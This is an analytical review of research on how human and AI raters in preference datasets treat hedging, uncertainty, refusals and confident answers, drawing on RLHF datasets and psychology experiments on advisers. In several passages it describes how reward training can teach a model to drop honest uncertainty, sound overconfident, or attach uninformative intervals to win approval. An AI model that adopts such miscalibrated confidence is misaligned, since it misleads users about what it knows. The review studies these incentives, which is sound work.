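Both texts in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a hard prompt can't by itself make hedges more common in the rejected texts. But the two texts may differ in quality, and Zhou and colleagues didn't control for correctness. This matters because, in their exam experiment, a model was right 53% of the time when it used a strengthener and 32% of the time when it hedged.

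Suppose a rater compares one answer of each kind and ignores the wording entirely. If the two answers are right or wrong independently, only the strengthened one is right in 0.53 × 0.68 = 36% of pairs, and only the hedged one in 0.47 × 0.32 = 15%. Let a be the chance that the rater picks the right answer when there is just one, and let the rater toss a coin in all other cases. The hedged answer then wins with probability

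0.5 − 0.21 × (a − 0.5),

which is 46% when a is 0.69. Raters who identified the right answer only 69% of the time could therefore produce the whole 8-point gap without minding hedges at all. The accuracy figures come from models that had mostly been told to express their certainty on exam questions, and the link between hedging and error may be weaker in summaries or conversation. Still, a rater with quite ordinary powers of judgement could generate a gap of this size.

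Length could bias the result in the opposite direction. Raters often favour longer answers, which have more room for hedges. That would put more hedges among the chosen answers and partly hide a penalty for hedging. The counts are not adjusted for length either, so the effect of the wording itself could be larger or smaller than 0.12, or even zero.

There is also some doubt about whether every label is a human choice. Zhou and colleagues took the four datasets from those used to train an open-source reward model, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), and they describe the choices in all four as human judgements. For three of them this is well supported:

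- OpenAI's summary comparisons are the labels from Stiennon and colleagues' raters.
- OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons concern answers to questions from a Reddit forum. People compared two model-written answers for factual accuracy and usefulness, according to *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024). The models had to collect references as they browsed the web, to make accuracy easier for people to judge, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues explain in *WebGPT*.
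- Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data consists of conversations with an AI assistant. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human preference data with machine-made data, uses this dataset and OpenAI's summaries as its human examples.

The fourth dataset is harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues call it "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", and OpenAssistant lists a dataset named "instruct-synthetic-prompt-responses". Both names suggest that a model wrote the prompts or the answers, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain who or what chose between the answers. A machine may also make that choice in synthetic data. *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, has a language model judge each of its own synthetic pairs 32 times and labels the majority winner as chosen. If a program or a model labeled the fourth dataset, its counts are not evidence about human raters.

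A single dataset could account for a difference this small. If the synthetic set made up a tenth of the pairs, and its rejected texts contained hedges 5.5 percentage points more often than its chosen ones, it would produce the entire pooled gap even if the human raters in the other three datasets had no preference. The paper contains no evidence that this happened, but the pooled figures can't rule it out. Separate counts for each dataset would show whether it did.

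The paper's other evidence on this point is a test in which the OpenAssistant reward model scored hedges lowest. Developers trained that model on the same four datasets, so the test is not an independent check on the labels.

### Counts on newer datasets

A later analysis of human choices gives more support to the idea that people prefer certainty. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than a list of phrases to judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They then measured how well the trait matched the visitors' choices.

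Their measure, strength, is (2p − 1) × v. Here v is the share of all pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait and the visitor has a preference, and p is the share of those pairs in which the visitor prefers the answer with more of the trait. Strength therefore equals that answer's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of pairs.

| The answer that... | Strength |
|---|---|
| is more verbose | +0.16 |
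| is more factually correct (as judged by the AI) | +0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | +0.10 |
| acknowledges its own limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

In every 100 pairs, the more confident answer won about 10 more than it lost, and the answer that admitted more uncertainty lost about 5 more than it won. Hedges in the older datasets have a strength of −0.0055, which is a net loss of about 0.55 per 100 pairs. Much of the difference may come from the method, since an AI comparing whole answers can find a difference in confidence in many pairs that contain none of the listed phrases. Strength also depends on how often a trait occurs, so it can't be used alone to tell how strong the preference is in the pairs where it does. A strength of −0.05 could mean that answers admitting more uncertainty win 45% of the time in half of all pairs, or 37.5%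 of the time in a fifth of them.

The preference for confident statements doesn't contradict the finding about strengtheners. An answer of plain statements sounds more confident than one full of hedges, so the +0.10 may partly reflect the penalty for expressing doubt. It may also reflect a preference for an assertive tone, even without phrases like "I'm certain". Comparing only answers without hedges would help separate these explanations.

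Findeis and colleagues also stress that their results are correlations. The preferred answers were longer, better formatted and more often correct in the AI's judgement, and any of these traits could accompany confidence. They did find a similar preference for confident answers in the PRISM dataset, so the pattern is not limited to Chatbot Arena users. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, mostly about controversial subjects, with raters from varied backgrounds.

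AI judges sometimes prefer answers with more hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) counted hedging expressions in VLFeedback, a dataset of model answers about images with preferences supplied by AI judges. Preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected ones, the reverse of the pattern in the four older datasets. The effect sizes can't be compared directly because this ratio is based on the number of expressions, while the older figures are based on the number of texts that contain at least one.

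The hedging words Liang and colleagues included were ones such as "suggesting" and "appears to be". In a picture description, "suggesting" may introduce an extra inference about the scene, and a judge could like the added detail. To test the wording more directly, the researchers changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" in 96 answers, keeping the underlying claims the same. Three recent AI judges scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. But the edits also added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", so the hedges may not account for the whole increase.

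## How the preference differs across seven feedback datasets

Zhou and colleagues pooled their counts, so they couldn't show which datasets the dislike of hedges came from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven datasets separately in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. Answers that expressed uncertainty instead of replying directly lost more often than they won, but answers that gave a view with its conditions did about as well as others. On contentious subjects, raters also marked down definite opinions.

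### How the method works

Zhou and colleagues started from a list of phrases. Movva and colleagues let a program find the ways in which paired answers differ, and only then checked which differences predicted the choice. They repeated four steps for each dataset:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turned each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's leaves a representation of how the two differ.
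2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if answer A shows more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that respect.
3. GPT-5 read five pairs with large values of a feature and described what they had in common, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then judged 300 other pairs by the description alone. The researchers kept the feature only if these judgements correlated reliably with its values.
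4. A logistic regression estimated how each feature relates to the choice:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers.

The first three steps do not use the raters' choices. They show what a dataset can measure, because if the two responses in every pair express the same amount of doubt, the labels contain no information about doubt.

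Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, with length held constant. The change is how often an answer wins when it shows more of the feature than the other answer, minus how often it wins when it shows less. They put the two answers in random order, so a change of −14 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other wins about 57%.

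Controlling for length deals with one weakness of the phrase counts, but the regression takes one feature at a time. If uncertain answers also tend to be vague, the estimate for uncertainty includes the penalty for vagueness. Feature descriptions such as "expresses uncertainty" are also approximate. Their average correlation with the features' values was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Uncertainty, directness and definite opinions

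The table lists the features closest to hedging, refusal and admitted inability. LMArena is the newer name of Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data. In Community Alignment, raters chose among four answers from one model. The Reddit data compare comments by upvotes. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset.

| Dataset | An answer that... | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs it wins when the two differ | Share of all pairs with this difference |
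|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 43% | 23% |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 45% | 12% |
| PRISM | won't give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 46% | 22% |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 34.5% | 16% |
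| LMArena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 39.5% | 22% |
| LMArena | claims it can provide images instead of saying it can't | −3 | 48.5% | 9% |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 | 50.5% | 12% |
| Community Alignment | is optimistic and omits critique | +12 | 56% | 10% |
| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 | 54% | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | gives definitive guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 54.5% | 12% |
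| PKU-SafeRLHF | uses tentative language instead of direct assertions | +3 | 51.5% | 12% |

The HH-RLHF result is close to the 45.5% that Zhou and colleagues' figures probably imply for hedged texts against plain ones. The two results aren't independent, because HH-RLHF was one of their four datasets. But the new figure shows the dislike in human-labeled data, which removes the worry that the synthetic dataset produced the whole effect.

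The LMArena results also agree with those of Findeis and colleagues, whose measure of strength is roughly the change in win rate multiplied by how often the two responses differ on the trait. Applied to the LMArena figures, this gives −0.31 × 0.16, or about −0.05, for refusals and −0.21 × 0.22, also about −0.05, for cautious framing. Both match the strengths Findeis and colleagues found for refusing and for acknowledging uncertainty. The two teams used quite different tools but may have used some of the same votes.

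Most of the large penalties are for answers that express doubt *instead of* answering. When doubt only qualifies a substantive answer, the penalty nearly disappears. In PKU-SafeRLHF, tentative language came out slightly ahead of direct assertion (+3). That difference is probably noise, since only seven of the dataset's 16 features reliably predicted choices and ten had larger effects than this one, but it is still hard to reconcile with a general dislike of tentative wording.

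Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and one explanation shows how a qualification can help. An answer about the language skills needed for a job said an intermediate level was enough for most positions but senior or research roles might require an advanced one. The rater liked that it distinguished between careers and called a competing answer "too strict".

The +12 for optimism has little bearing on whether raters would accept an over-positive account of a task. The fuller description of the feature limits it to answers that omit "social and systemic critique", and raters who preferred these answers may just have wanted travel or career advice without a discussion of injustice.

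PRISM raters penalized definite opinions, but penalized having no opinion more. They also favored a neutral tone (+9) and neutral discussion of religion (+9). Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted the model to engage with contentious questions in a balanced way. A model that learned from this data only to avoid uncertainty would not match that preference.

### Doubt and deflection in one feature

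Each dataset has its own features, so the feature descriptions don't match exactly across datasets. To compare datasets more uniformly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets against the same twelve descriptions, including "expresses uncertainty or lack of knowledge instead of providing specific information". Several preferences changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes, for instance, helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. The uncertainty description combines doubt with missing information, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a hedge to an otherwise identical answer.

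Deflection and expressed uncertainty are hard to separate in HH-RLHF. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they again found a feature for answers that deflect the question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". The assistant in this dataset sometimes claims to be confused without good reason. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks for pranks to play on a nerd at school. The assistant replies that it doesn't really understand the request and asks which nerd. A rater could reject this reply without being biased against honest uncertainty.

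Movva and colleagues write that HH-RLHF raters consistently disfavored uncertainty or clarifying questions, but their own list of features shows mixed results for clarifying questions. In one feature, raters preferred direct advice to asking for clarification (+7). In another, they slightly preferred answers that asked for clarification instead of giving information (+3). A third feature, asking for clarification when the question was unclear, had no effect.

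The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, but kept ambiguous cases. They did this because correctness might dominate raters' choices on such questions, and an embedding is unlikely to encode it. The analysis therefore can't show whether raters choose wrong direct answers over hedged ones. It mostly covers requests for advice, opinions and creative writing. "I don't know" is seldom the best reply to those requests, so a preference against it is easier to defend there than on a factual question the model can't answer.

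All these results are correlations, and a feature's name may not explain why raters rejected a response. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, one of the largest effects, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that the problem was relevance rather than hostility to the environment. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, one model urged them to rent or buy second-hand, and raters probably rejected the advice because it didn't fit the question. Uncertainty may likewise lose because it appears where the user needed no caution.

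A correlation can still do harm in training, because a reward model can learn it even if it doesn't reflect what raters cared about. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

The features also explain some datasets much better than others. They achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Most of what a reward model can predict about HH-RLHF choices is therefore not captured by these features, which include the one with the −14 figure. Some of it depends on the prompt, since letting the effect of an answer's content vary with the prompt improved predictions on HH-RLHF more than average. This would make sense if raters welcome a cautious answer to one question and reject it for another.

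### Why the sign changes

Some of the variation comes from the subject matter. PRISM encouraged conversations about divisive topics such as abortion and religion, where a definite answer means taking a side. Reddit users often want advice, and a reply that commits to a recommendation is more useful to them. Many questions in Community Alignment are about travel, clothes or hobbies, where the best answer depends on the person asking.

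The datasets also differ in who judges and how. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so a refusal denies them something they asked for. Anthropic's raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests by about 57 to 43. Reddit users upvote individual comments and don't have to compare one with another.

Instructions to raters could matter too. OpenAI, for example, told its InstructGPT raters to reward epistemic humility. Movva and colleagues can't measure this effect because no two of their datasets differ only in their instructions. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, yet the features that emerged were very different.

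The likely reason is how the organizers produced the answers. PRISM drew them from 21 language models, some of which discussed abortion while others declined. Community Alignment used one model and asked it for four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differ in what they recommend but seldom in whether they respond. None of its 31 features describes refusing or expressing ignorance. Its raters may dislike both, but they had little chance to show it.

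How the pairs were selected affects the size of the measured effects. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the best and worst of four ranked answers. For Reddit, they required the preferred comment to have at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. Both rules select clear-cut cases, which tends to enlarge effects. PRISM's −14 for withholding an opinion may therefore reflect a weaker preference than HH-RLHF's −14 for uncertainty. Because subject, people, instructions and sampling all differ between datasets, the comparison can't isolate how much each contributes.

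### Refusals and image requests on LMArena

The largest effect on LMArena is the −31 for refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests alongside answers that complied. In one pair, a user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it, the other said it wasn't comfortable doing so, and the user chose the interview. Users nearly always chose the less safe answer in such pairs. The models could have written what the users wanted, so these were votes against refusing a request rather than against admitting inability.

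Dislike of being refused doesn't fully explain the preference either. Answers that avoided sexual description lost 14 points, and the effect remained after the researchers dropped every pair containing an explicit refusal. Explicit refusals appeared in 8.8% of pairs, while the refusal feature was active in 16%. Close to half of the pairs behind the −31 therefore contain no explicit refusal, so the feature must also respond to something broader, such as partial or evasive compliance.

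To test whether editing the labels would help, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on the safety part of a benchmark was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Its performance on other skills didn't measurably change. Zhou and colleagues had suggested swapping labels to correct the bias against hedging, but Movva and colleagues didn't try it on uncertainty. Choosing which labels to swap would be harder there, because judging whether a model's doubt was justified requires knowing what the model knew, while a correct refusal of a toxic request is fairly easy to recognize.

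The image feature is a much closer match for admitted inability. In these pairs, one model claims that it can generate or provide images and the other says that it can't. The admission won about 51.5% of the time, 3 points more than the claim, which is the opposite of the result for refusals. The difference is probably not statistically reliable, because only seven of LMArena's 22 features predicted votes reliably and eleven had larger effects than this one. The safest reading is that visitors did not noticeably penalize the admission.

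The users were also unusually well placed to judge, because they could see at once when a model promised a picture and none appeared. An admission of failure may fare worse against a false claim that takes work to check.

Stock disclaimers about being an AI also mention limits, but answers containing them did worse in three datasets. PRISM answers that didn't mention being a language model gained 8 points. In the Tulu 3 data, answers with statements about being an AI and its capabilities or limitations lost 20 points, though an AI judge supplied most of those labels. LMArena answers lost only 3 points for saying that an AI has no personal experiences or opinions. A disclaimer like "As an AI, I have no opinions" gives users little information about the task, unlike "I can't produce images", which lets them know not to wait for one.

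### A study that finds refusals equally common on both sides

Oprea and Bâra conclude from HH-RLHF that refusal alone is not a strong factor in human preference. Refusals appeared in about 72–73% of both chosen and rejected texts. Adding a refusal indicator to a text-based reward model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A toxicity score raised it to 0.80.

Oprea and Bâra's results differ from those of Movva and colleagues partly because Oprea and Bâra compared total rates among chosen and rejected texts, where opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose refusals win 57 of 100 pairs involving harmful requests and 43 of 100 pairs involving harmless ones. The chosen and rejected texts then each contain 100 refusals, even though raters cared about refusal in both groups. This could have happened in HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness data.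 Movva and colleagues did find preferences in both directions there. Raters disfavored answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, but also answers that deflected.

The reward model's input already includes the response text, with any "I'm sorry, but I can't", so the gain from adding the refusal indicator measures only what it contributes beyond that text. The small gain therefore doesn't show that refusal hardly matters.

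The 72–73% rate is also suspiciously high for genuine refusals. Oprea and Bâra don't explain how they detected refusals, and their detector may count many apologies and expressions of confusion. The texts they measured average about 950 characters, with the same maximum length on both sides, which suggests they are whole conversations and not just final replies. The two texts in a pair share their earlier turns, so if the detector read those turns, any refusal in them would count on both sides and make the two rates more similar. The study is therefore weak evidence against a preference about refusals, and it did not measure hedging.

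### When raters disagree

Raters can want opposite things even when the average shows a clear preference. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each rater. The most divisive trait was the use of prose instead of bulleted lists, which most raters disliked but an estimated 18% preferred. Raters disagreed less about direct, practical answers. The average coefficient for these was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across raters, which implies that about 4% of raters leaned against them.

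For answers that depend on circumstances, the average preference was close to zero. This feature is among neither the five most divisive nor the five least, so its standard deviation is between 0.08 and 0.21. Roughly half the raters would then mildly like such answers and half mildly dislike them. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn almost no preference for or against them.

Disagreement is common in other datasets too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual labels from two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Raters favored different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, after the researchers excluded pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. Answer length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.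 Unclear prompts accounted for about a fifth in each, and a disagreement could have several causes.

Disputes over what a model can do made up only 4% of the disagreements in each dataset. In one example, a user typed "Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??". One model replied that it couldn't evaluate the expression, while the other offered an interpretation. Some raters evidently accepted the admission even though a reasonable guess was available. Such disputes account for less than 2% of all pairs in either dataset, so these data provide little information about how people respond when a model admits it can't do something.

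When several raters label the same pair of responses, developers often keep only the majority's choice, which makes a contested pair look like a clear one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave similarly decisive scores to pairs on which raters split and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. If a bare majority dislikes a kind of caution, the model may learn to avoid it almost as firmly as something everyone dislikes.

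Differences between the datasets may have little to do with their raters' demographics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that age was the main demographic source of disagreement about which models are best. But Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge. Both findings can be true if age matters more than other demographic traits but none of them matters much. Individuals' styles of judging were stable across unrelated comparisons, so two datasets with similar demographics could still differ because different people took part.

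In Prolific's data, wins for more effective answers outnumbered wins for longer or more flattering ones by about 2.5 to 1, which also counts against the view that raters mainly reward surface qualities. Pooling everyone's preferences more than doubled the apparent reward for flattery, which is another reason to be wary of pooled figures.

Raters can also be inconsistent with themselves. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert notes that preferences drift during labeling and depend on how the question is framed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that people often construct a preference on the spot when they had none. Developers probably can't solve this by removing a few careless raters. In the paper's analysis of a dataset called PluriHarms, most raters were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied gradually, with no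 separate group of bad raters.

Random inconsistency in raters' choices makes measured preferences look weaker than they are. If 30% of the HH-RLHF labels were random, the 14-point penalty for uncertainty and deflection would be about 20 points among the labels that reflected a real preference. Requiring raters to pick a winner could add many random labels when they compare responses on honesty. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, people chose a tie 65% of the time when they compared models on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when they picked an overall winner.

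## Cases in which people accept or reward uncertainty

People don't always penalize uncertainty. In experiments on human advisers, most participants preferred "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" to "The Cubs will win", although they disliked advisers who began with "I am not sure". People also turn against confident advisers who prove to be wrong. Raters who compare AI answers seldom learn which answer was right, and the hedges they see are often vague, like "I'm not sure". Their situation is closer to that of participants in the experiments where people preferred confident advisers.

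### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment their impression of how many judgments an adviser got right depended partly on the adviser's confidence.

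Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which appears to describe the same research, adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. A two-to-one preference is a gap of 0.69 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while Zhou and colleagues' figures probably imply a gap of 0.18 for plain over hedged texts. The comparison is loose because the advisers differed in little except confidence, while two AI answers usually differ in many ways.

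Trusting confident people is often sensible, because people who know more tend to be more confident. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people presume confidence to be justified until they get evidence about how well it matches accuracy. If so, the preference for confident people should weaken when that evidence is available, or when nobody could justify the confident claim.

### An unsure adviser and an uncertain event

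Both advisers in Price and Stone's experiments gave probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether people would prefer a flat prediction to a probability. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), with 11 studies and 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people read advice and then predicted the results of basketball or baseball games due to start that day, and they earned more if they were right. The researchers derived the advice from betting markets, so it was always sound. They varied how confident the adviser sounded and, separately, how certain the advice was.

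The table shows how participants rated each wording against confident or certain advice. The results come from extracts in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) and from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

| Wording | Rating |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but..." | Lower |
| "I am very confident that..." | Higher |
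| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance..." | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that..." | The same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points | No lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers, which is closer to what raters do. When one adviser gave an approximate probability and the other a flat prediction, 83.8% chose the adviser who gave the probability when that adviser came first, and 82.4% did when that adviser came second. This preference is a gap of about 1.6 on the Bradley-Terry scale, much larger than the penalty for hedging in preference data and in the opposite direction.

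Gaertig and Simmons conclude that people dislike unsure advisers but not uncertain advice. This distinction explains most of the table but not the result for "probably", which describes the game rather than the adviser's state of mind. "Will probably win" and "more likely to win" mean nearly the same thing, yet only "probably" made people judge the adviser less favorably. Perhaps people react badly to a qualifier that weakens a prediction without giving them specific information they can use, such as "57%".

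In a survey about science reporting in *Generics in science communication* (2026), 64% of participants favored wording such as "the study suggests", and only 6% favored an unqualified general claim, which many called overconfident. But participants rated hedged conclusions as less credible than unhedged ones. The hedged conclusions also included "might" claims, which most participants disliked when they explained their preferences. Unlike "might", "the study suggests" shows the reader where the doubt comes from (a single study).

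The result for probabilities also conflicts less with the confidence heuristic than it seems to. In a laboratory version of the experiment, participants preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the uncertain advice gave a higher probability. People may want a probability but prefer a high one, which would explain why Price and Stone's students favored the more extreme adviser.

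People are unusually likely to accept uncertain advice about sports results, because everyone knows that nobody can be sure of them. An adviser who says that the Cubs "will win" clearly claims too much. By contrast, the opening date of a bridge is a settled fact, so an adviser who gives a 57% chance that it was 1932 mainly shows that they haven't looked it up. PRISM raters' dislike of definitive opinions on contentious subjects may be closer to the sports case, since those questions have no agreed answer either.

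In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to measure how readily people question their first thoughts. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that certainty was possible. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if their average confidence was lower. A model that hedges selectively might therefore seem more expert than one that always sounds sure, at least to people who see many of its answers.

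People may accept a statement of uncertainty without checking whether it is justified. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) describes 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who mostly predicted points or hits in sports games. After making a prediction, participants saw an adviser's best guess, such as 45 points. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most studies, participants then chose which of the two predictions to submit for a cash bonus.

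The interval made participants about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess over their own. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was statistically significant in only five of the ten about sports. It did not depend on the quality of the advice, and an interval made even random advice more persuasive, possibly because people whose own guess falls outside the interval start to doubt it. A model trained on such choices could learn to attach plausible intervals to everything, whether or not they reflected its actual uncertainty. The advice came from a statistical model in all but two of the studies, so the result doesn't depend on having a human adviser.

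### After people learn who was right

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, showed that an error hurts a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure one's. In one of their two experiments, described in Jarrett (2007), *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the main witness was certain or unsure and did or didn't make an error. The error was to say that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. An unsure prosecution witness who made the error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who didn't.

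In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure one more credible. This experiment is the more convincing of the two, because the same people changed their minds and the transcript study had only about 12 students per version.

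Later work supports the result with more people and real incentives. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked participants to estimate people's weight from photographs of their head and shoulders, and rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. A fictional adviser then gave a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unsure ones. Some advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five. Participants rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5 on items such as "I trusted my advisor" and "I liked my advisor".

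| Study and feedback | Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (184 people), free feedback | Right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Study 1, free feedback | Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Study 2 (377 people), free feedback | Right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Study 2, free feedback | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Study 2, no feedback | Right or wrong | 3.54 | 3.20 |

In the first study, confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 points and lowered an inaccurate adviser's by 0.61. For an adviser who doesn't know whether their advice will be accurate, sounding confident therefore raises the expected rating only if the chance of being right is above 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.33), or about 65%. Without feedback, confidence raised ratings by 0.34 points regardless of accuracy.

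These results also limit what the sports experiments can show about numerical wording. All of the advisers in the weight experiment stated their confidence as a percentage, and without feedback people still preferred those who gave a high one. They were also more persuaded by them. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the share of the distance that people moved towards the advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

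This was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unsure ones. Some of that difference is reasonable, since advice given with 30% confidence deserves less weight than advice given with 95%, but here confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Sah and colleagues also required some participants to give up a lottery ticket each time they wanted feedback on a photograph. Participants did so only about 22% of the time. Those with a confident adviser requested feedback on an average of 0.63 photographs out of five, compared with 1.58 for those with an unsure adviser, so confidence discouraged the checking that could have shown it was unwarranted. Checking can similarly take raters time, so giving them the opportunity to check may do much less to remove the preference for confidence than showing them the result.

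Even when people are given information about accuracy, it has to be easy to use. Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser, although both advisers made the same number of correct calls. Sah and colleagues suspect that these students found it harder to compare confidence with results than Tenney's participants did. Age also makes a difference. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a set of four experiments, adults discredited informants whose confidence didn't match their accuracy, but children aged five and six did not.

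### What developers tell raters to reward

Raters might also reward hedging because their employer asks them to. The InstructGPT team suspected that their own instructions about epistemic humility had this effect. The conjecture is untested, but if it is right, it would be the most relevant counter-case, because it involves the same kind of preference data that companies use in training.

A test would need two groups of raters to compare the same answers, with only one group given the instruction about humility. It would also have to rule out other causes of the hedging. InstructGPT learned from human-written examples before it learned from comparisons, and cautious examples could have taught it to hedge. Even if the instruction did cause the hedging, the result was hardly a success. The model's evasive answer about the cannonball suggests that raters following the instruction may have rewarded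 doubt where none was needed.

### Training on whether a listener believes the answer

Developers can also avoid asking people which answer they like. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener would accept an answer and whether the answer was correct. They built their training data as follows:

1. A language model, the "speaker", gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with instructions to express its confidence.
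2. A program deleted the answer from each response but kept the wording around it, such as "I'm very sure that it was".
3. A second model, the "listener", estimated the probability that it would accept the answer. The researchers counted anything above 0.66, the median, as acceptance.
4. They paired responses to the same question and chose between them in this order:

correct and accepted = wrong and rejected > correct and rejected > wrong and accepted.

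They then trained the speaker on about 14,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This ordering favors hedges that lead the listener to reject wrong answers and penalizes hedges that lead it to reject right ones. Training therefore pushes the speaker to sound sure only when it is likely to be correct.

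To test whether this worked on people, the researchers recruited five raters to play a trivia game with a "teammate". The raters accepted or rejected answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, gave before and after the training. The researchers dropped questions the raters already knew the answer to. The table is calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
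|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

After the training, raters accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and accepted correct ones about as often as before. Both versions of the model gave 37 correct answers, so the improvement came from how the model expressed itself, not from greater knowledge.

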